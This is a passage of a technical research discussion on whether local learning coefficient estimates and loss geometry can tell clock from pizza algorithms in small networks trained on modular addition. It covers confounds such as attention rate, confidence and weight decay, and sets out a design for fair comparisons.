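The objection is weaker when the restriction doesn't favour either algorithm. Clock and pizza networks both have circles, embeddings and hidden units, and a researcher can group the input pairs by a − b in either. Measuring one frequency's hidden units on nearly opposite pairs therefore assumes that the network uses circles, but doesn't assume how it combines the two points. The result could support either algorithm or fall in between.

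Someone must still find the circles and work out what each algorithm predicts before running such a test. The test could help confirm a label, but it wouldn't support the stronger claim that loss geometry can identify the algorithm without anyone examining the network's internals. Restricting the measurement by architecture alone, for example to all the perceptron's weights, requires fewer assumptions. But nobody has worked out what value to expect for a clock or a pizza under that restriction, so a difference between two networks would be hard to interpret.

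## What else differs between a clock network and a pizza network

A difference between the estimated LLCs of Model A, the pizza example, and Model B, the clock example, might not come from their algorithms. The two networks also differ in architecture, in their frequencies and in how confident their predictions are for each pair. Some of these factors could produce an LLC difference between networks that use the same algorithm, and others could hide a difference that the algorithms do cause.

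### Attention rate and width

Models A and B have different loss surfaces. The attention rate α is a fixed setting, not a weight, so the same weights generally have different losses at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 0, each query or key weight, used to compute the attention shares, adds an exactly flat direction. A network of width 128 has 32,768 query and key weights, about 15% of its total. With learned attention, these weights can raise the LLC and the Hessian's rank and trace.

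These weights can add at most 6,962 to the LLC. They affect the outputs only through one attention share per head for each pair (a, b). With four heads and 3,481 pairs, there are 13,924 such shares, and the weights can raise the LLC by at most half that number.

For attention rates between 0 and 1, the curvature in these directions is proportional to α² if the weights stay the same. This scaling changes the LLC estimate but not the exact LLC. With p = 59 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 at α = 1 would add 0.49 to the estimate, but the same direction would add only 0.15 at α = 0.1. As α rises in a sweep over attention rates, this effect pushes the estimates up, and clocks also become more common.

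The formula for the attention rate also changes the total attention weight. Learned attention shares add up to 1, but constant attention gives each of the two positions a weight of 1, so at attention rate α the total is 2 − α. At low rates, a small change to what attention carries over has up to twice the effect it has at α = 1. This would tend to make pizzas look sharper without changing their exact LLC. Mixing widths could also raise the pizzas' average LLC, if Cullen and colleagues are right that the LLC grows with width.

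Using learned attention and the same width for every network removes these differences, but the attention weights could still produce a gap in LLC. A pizza network doesn't need unequal attention, so weight decay may shrink its query and key weights towards zero. Attention scores depend on products of the two, so near zero the loss rises only as the fourth power of their size, which lowers the LLC. The lower LLC would reflect the mechanism, but the same difference would already be visible in the size of the weights. A weight-refined LLC that leaves out these weights would show whether anything else differs.

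### Confidence and the missing minimum

Because scaling up the logits of a fully accurate network always lowers its cross-entropy, that loss has no minimum at finite weights. The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to these networks with this loss.

In practice weight decay stops the scaling, and the curvature depends on where the scaling stops. If a network gives the right answer a probability q close to 1, its loss on that pair is about 1 − q. The factor q(1 − q), through which confidence affects curvature, is also about 1 − q. So a network with a tenth of the loss is roughly ten times flatter, other things being equal.

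This can make the estimate nearly meaningless. The perceptron in which Zhong and colleagues found the 44-unit pizza circuit had a loss of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. At p = 59 and γ = 1, a direction in such a network would add ¼ to the estimate only if it changed the gaps between logits by about 60 per unit of weight. The loss would barely keep the sampler near the trained weights, so it could drift far from the solution.

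Comparing networks with the same average loss removes much of this effect, because confidence should then contribute about equally to the two traces. But a pizza network's loss comes mostly from nearly antipodal pairs, where its margins are small, while an ideal clock network's loss is even across pairs. The pizza network's curvature would therefore come from fewer pairs. This would tend to lower its LLC estimate, because one very steep direction adds less to the estimate than several moderate ones with the same total curvature.

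The slope that remains at the end of training also lowers the estimate. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, training can settle only where the gradient of the loss equals minus the decay coefficient times the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) trained networks for addition modulo 31 with a coefficient of 0.001 and a final weight norm of about 26, which implies a gradient of length 0.026. With γ = 1, that slope would lower the estimate by roughly 6 at most. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient, so a researcher would have to measure the slope for their networks.

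If the sampler finds a lower loss than it started with, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps in a longer chain. A much larger γ would keep the sampler near its starting point, but it would mask the shape of the loss.

Another option is to sample with a different loss. Adding the weight penalty gives the loss a minimum, but it also curves directions that were flat, so each weight with no effect on the outputs would add ½ to the LLC. Lžičař softens the targets instead. With his setting and p = 59, the right answer would have a target probability of 26%, and the rest would be split equally among the other 58 answers. To match these targets exactly, a network needs all 29 frequencies at equal strength and logits that don't depend on a − b, so training on them would remove the dependence on a − b that defines the pizza algorithm.

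The KL divergence from the network's own predictions, which Ji and colleagues used on Pythia-1B, seems the best loss to use here because it requires neither a weight penalty nor new targets. The network's confidence still affects the curvature of this loss, so it would be worth repeating the measurement with squared differences between logits, where confidence doesn't have this effect.

### Training settings, frequencies and hybrids

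The optimiser and weight decay can greatly affect the LLC. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) compares solutions that different optimisers reached after grokking. The SGD and AdamW solutions had the same order of singularity, with the loss rising as the sixth power of distance along the measured direction, but the LLC restricted to one block of weights differed thirtyfold. The paper describes one solution as dense, reached without weight decay, and the other as compressed. This fits the expectation that weight decay lowers the LLC by pruning what a network doesn't need.

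Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used a learning rate three times higher for learned attention than for constant attention. Higher learning rates lowered the LLC in Lau and colleagues' image classifiers, so this difference could lower the LLCs of the supposed clocks.

Weight norms aren't directly comparable between Models A and B either. At α = 0 the query and key weights have no gradient, and Zhong and colleagues' settings shrink such weights by 0.2% per step. The weights therefore halve about every 350 steps and are almost zero after 20,000, which lowers Model A's total norm for a reason unrelated to how it adds numbers. A larger norm can accompany either lower or higher curvature, so it is unknown whether this reduction would raise or lower Model A's curvature.

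Differences in training time would probably make pizzas look more complex. Pizza-like patterns can fade during training while the LLC falls and the Hessian trace rises, at least in Cullen and colleagues' networks. If a sample includes networks at different stages of training, its pizzas may have higher LLCs and lower traces only because they are less fully trained.

The number of frequencies affects both the geometry and whether a network is labelled a clock or a pizza. A pizza with many circles can look more like a clock because the extra circles even out its dependence on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that a learned-attention network's two scores depend partly on how its frequencies fit together. Whether extra circles raise the LLC depends on whether the network needs them all, and nobody has tested this for clocks and pizzas.

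Hybrid networks, which mix the two algorithms, would shrink the gap between the clock and pizza averages whichever group they were counted in.

### Pairs from steering the learning rule

Sager and colleagues change which solution a network reaches by changing its learning rule, which consists of the method that assigns a learning signal to each hidden unit and the optimiser that turns those signals into updates. Their main networks are perceptrons that concatenate the two inputs and have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units.

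With backpropagation and Adam, about 84 units in the first hidden layer end up nearly unused. Sager and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks a unit's weights when its gradient is too small to counteract the decay. When they rescaled the gradients of the units' incoming weights to the same length, every unit stayed in use. They measure how many units are in use with an effective number of units, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the length of a unit's outgoing weight vector.

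| Measurement, p = 31 | Ordinary gradients | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective units out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Weight norm | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Average margin on training pairs | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy with only the six strongest frequencies | 86% | 69% |

None of these networks uses the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every learning rule in the main comparison. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in the logits, compared with 19% for artificial pizza logits. The study therefore has no clock–pizza pairs, though it does include pairs of networks that have the same label and use their units very differently.

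Nobody seems to have measured the LLCs of these pairs of networks. If the LLC is proportional to the number of active units, as Cullen and colleagues' formula for quadratic networks suggests, it would be about 50% to 65% higher with equalised gradients. At a width of 2,048, the effective numbers of units were 332 and 2,046, though both kinds of network answered 99.8% of unseen input pairs correctly. If the LLCs of networks with the same label differed that much, a smaller gap between clocks and pizzas would be hard to attribute to the algorithm.

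The paired networks aren't perfectly matched, since the equalised ones spread their computation over more frequencies. The clock formula also explains only 57% of the variance in the ordinary networks' logits and 42% in the equalised ones', so saying that both run "the same algorithm" leaves much of their output unexplained. It might be cleaner to measure one network before and after a switch to equalised gradients. When Sager and colleagues made this switch after grokking, the effective share of units rose from 60% to above 95% within 300 passes through the data, and accuracy on unseen input pairs stayed above 98%.

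The data reweighting that Wang and Murfet used on bracket sequences might produce actual clock–pizza pairs. But using it here would be partly circular, because it works by raising the LLC of the unwanted solution, and the LLC is the quantity being compared. Researchers would also have to measure both networks on the same unweighted table, since reweighting the data changes the loss.

### A fair comparison

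The cleanest pairs would be a clock and a pizza that differ only in their random starts. Near the attention rate where clocks replace pizzas, networks with the same width and training settings may get different labels. Many of them may be hybrids, though, so finding no gap there would mean little. Fully learned attention at a width of 1,024 could give clearer examples of both, but Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to get one pizza.

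Gradient symmetricity should be computed over all 205,379 triples, as in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' measurements. With 100 random triples, even an ideal clock's score would vary by about 0.07 from one draw to the next. The networks should also have the same training length, the same number of frequencies and about the same training loss.

Pairs of clocks and pairs of pizzas would serve as the negative control, showing how much the geometry varies between networks with the same label. Memorising networks would serve as the positive control. If a measure can't distinguish them from generalising networks, we can't conclude anything about the algorithms from its failure to distinguish clocks from pizzas.

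Some of Sager and colleagues' learning rules produced memorising networks with the same architecture and training pairs. With feedback alignment, which sends learning signals back through fixed random weights, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. But the memorising networks had much larger weights in directions that don't affect the training outputs, with a norm of 26 to 135, compared with averages of 5.3 to 8.5 for rules that grokked. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks are more closely matched in loss, because their training loss barely changed as they went from memorising to generalising.

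The number of networks needed to detect a gap between the two labels' averages depends on the spread within each label. If the standard deviation is 5%, roughly in line with the 10% range that Panickssery and Vaintrob reported, about 17 networks per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gap. A 2% gap would require about 100 per label. If a third of the runs have circular embeddings and these split evenly between the labels, 100 runs would yield about 17 networks per label. But with a 5% gap, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify only 69% of individual networks correctly. Classifying 95% correctly would require a gap of about 16%.

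Clocks and pizzas may need different sampler settings, but tuning them separately could itself create a gap between their LLC estimates. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that using the same settings throughout gave some negative LLC estimates, because some chains dropped into a different solution. For its known solutions, the paper uses step sizes tuned by hand for each group. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the right step size depends on the local geometry as well as model size.

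Researchers could avoid this by choosing the settings without knowing the labels. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a suitable procedure: sweep over the settings and inspect the loss traces before taking the main measurements. That paper uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, whereas Cullen and colleagues used the same nβ with γ = 5. A direction with curvature 0.1 adds 0.50 to the estimate at γ = 0.01 and 0.19 at γ = 5. A study of clocks and pizzas should therefore report the gap and the spread across random starts at every setting that passes the checks.
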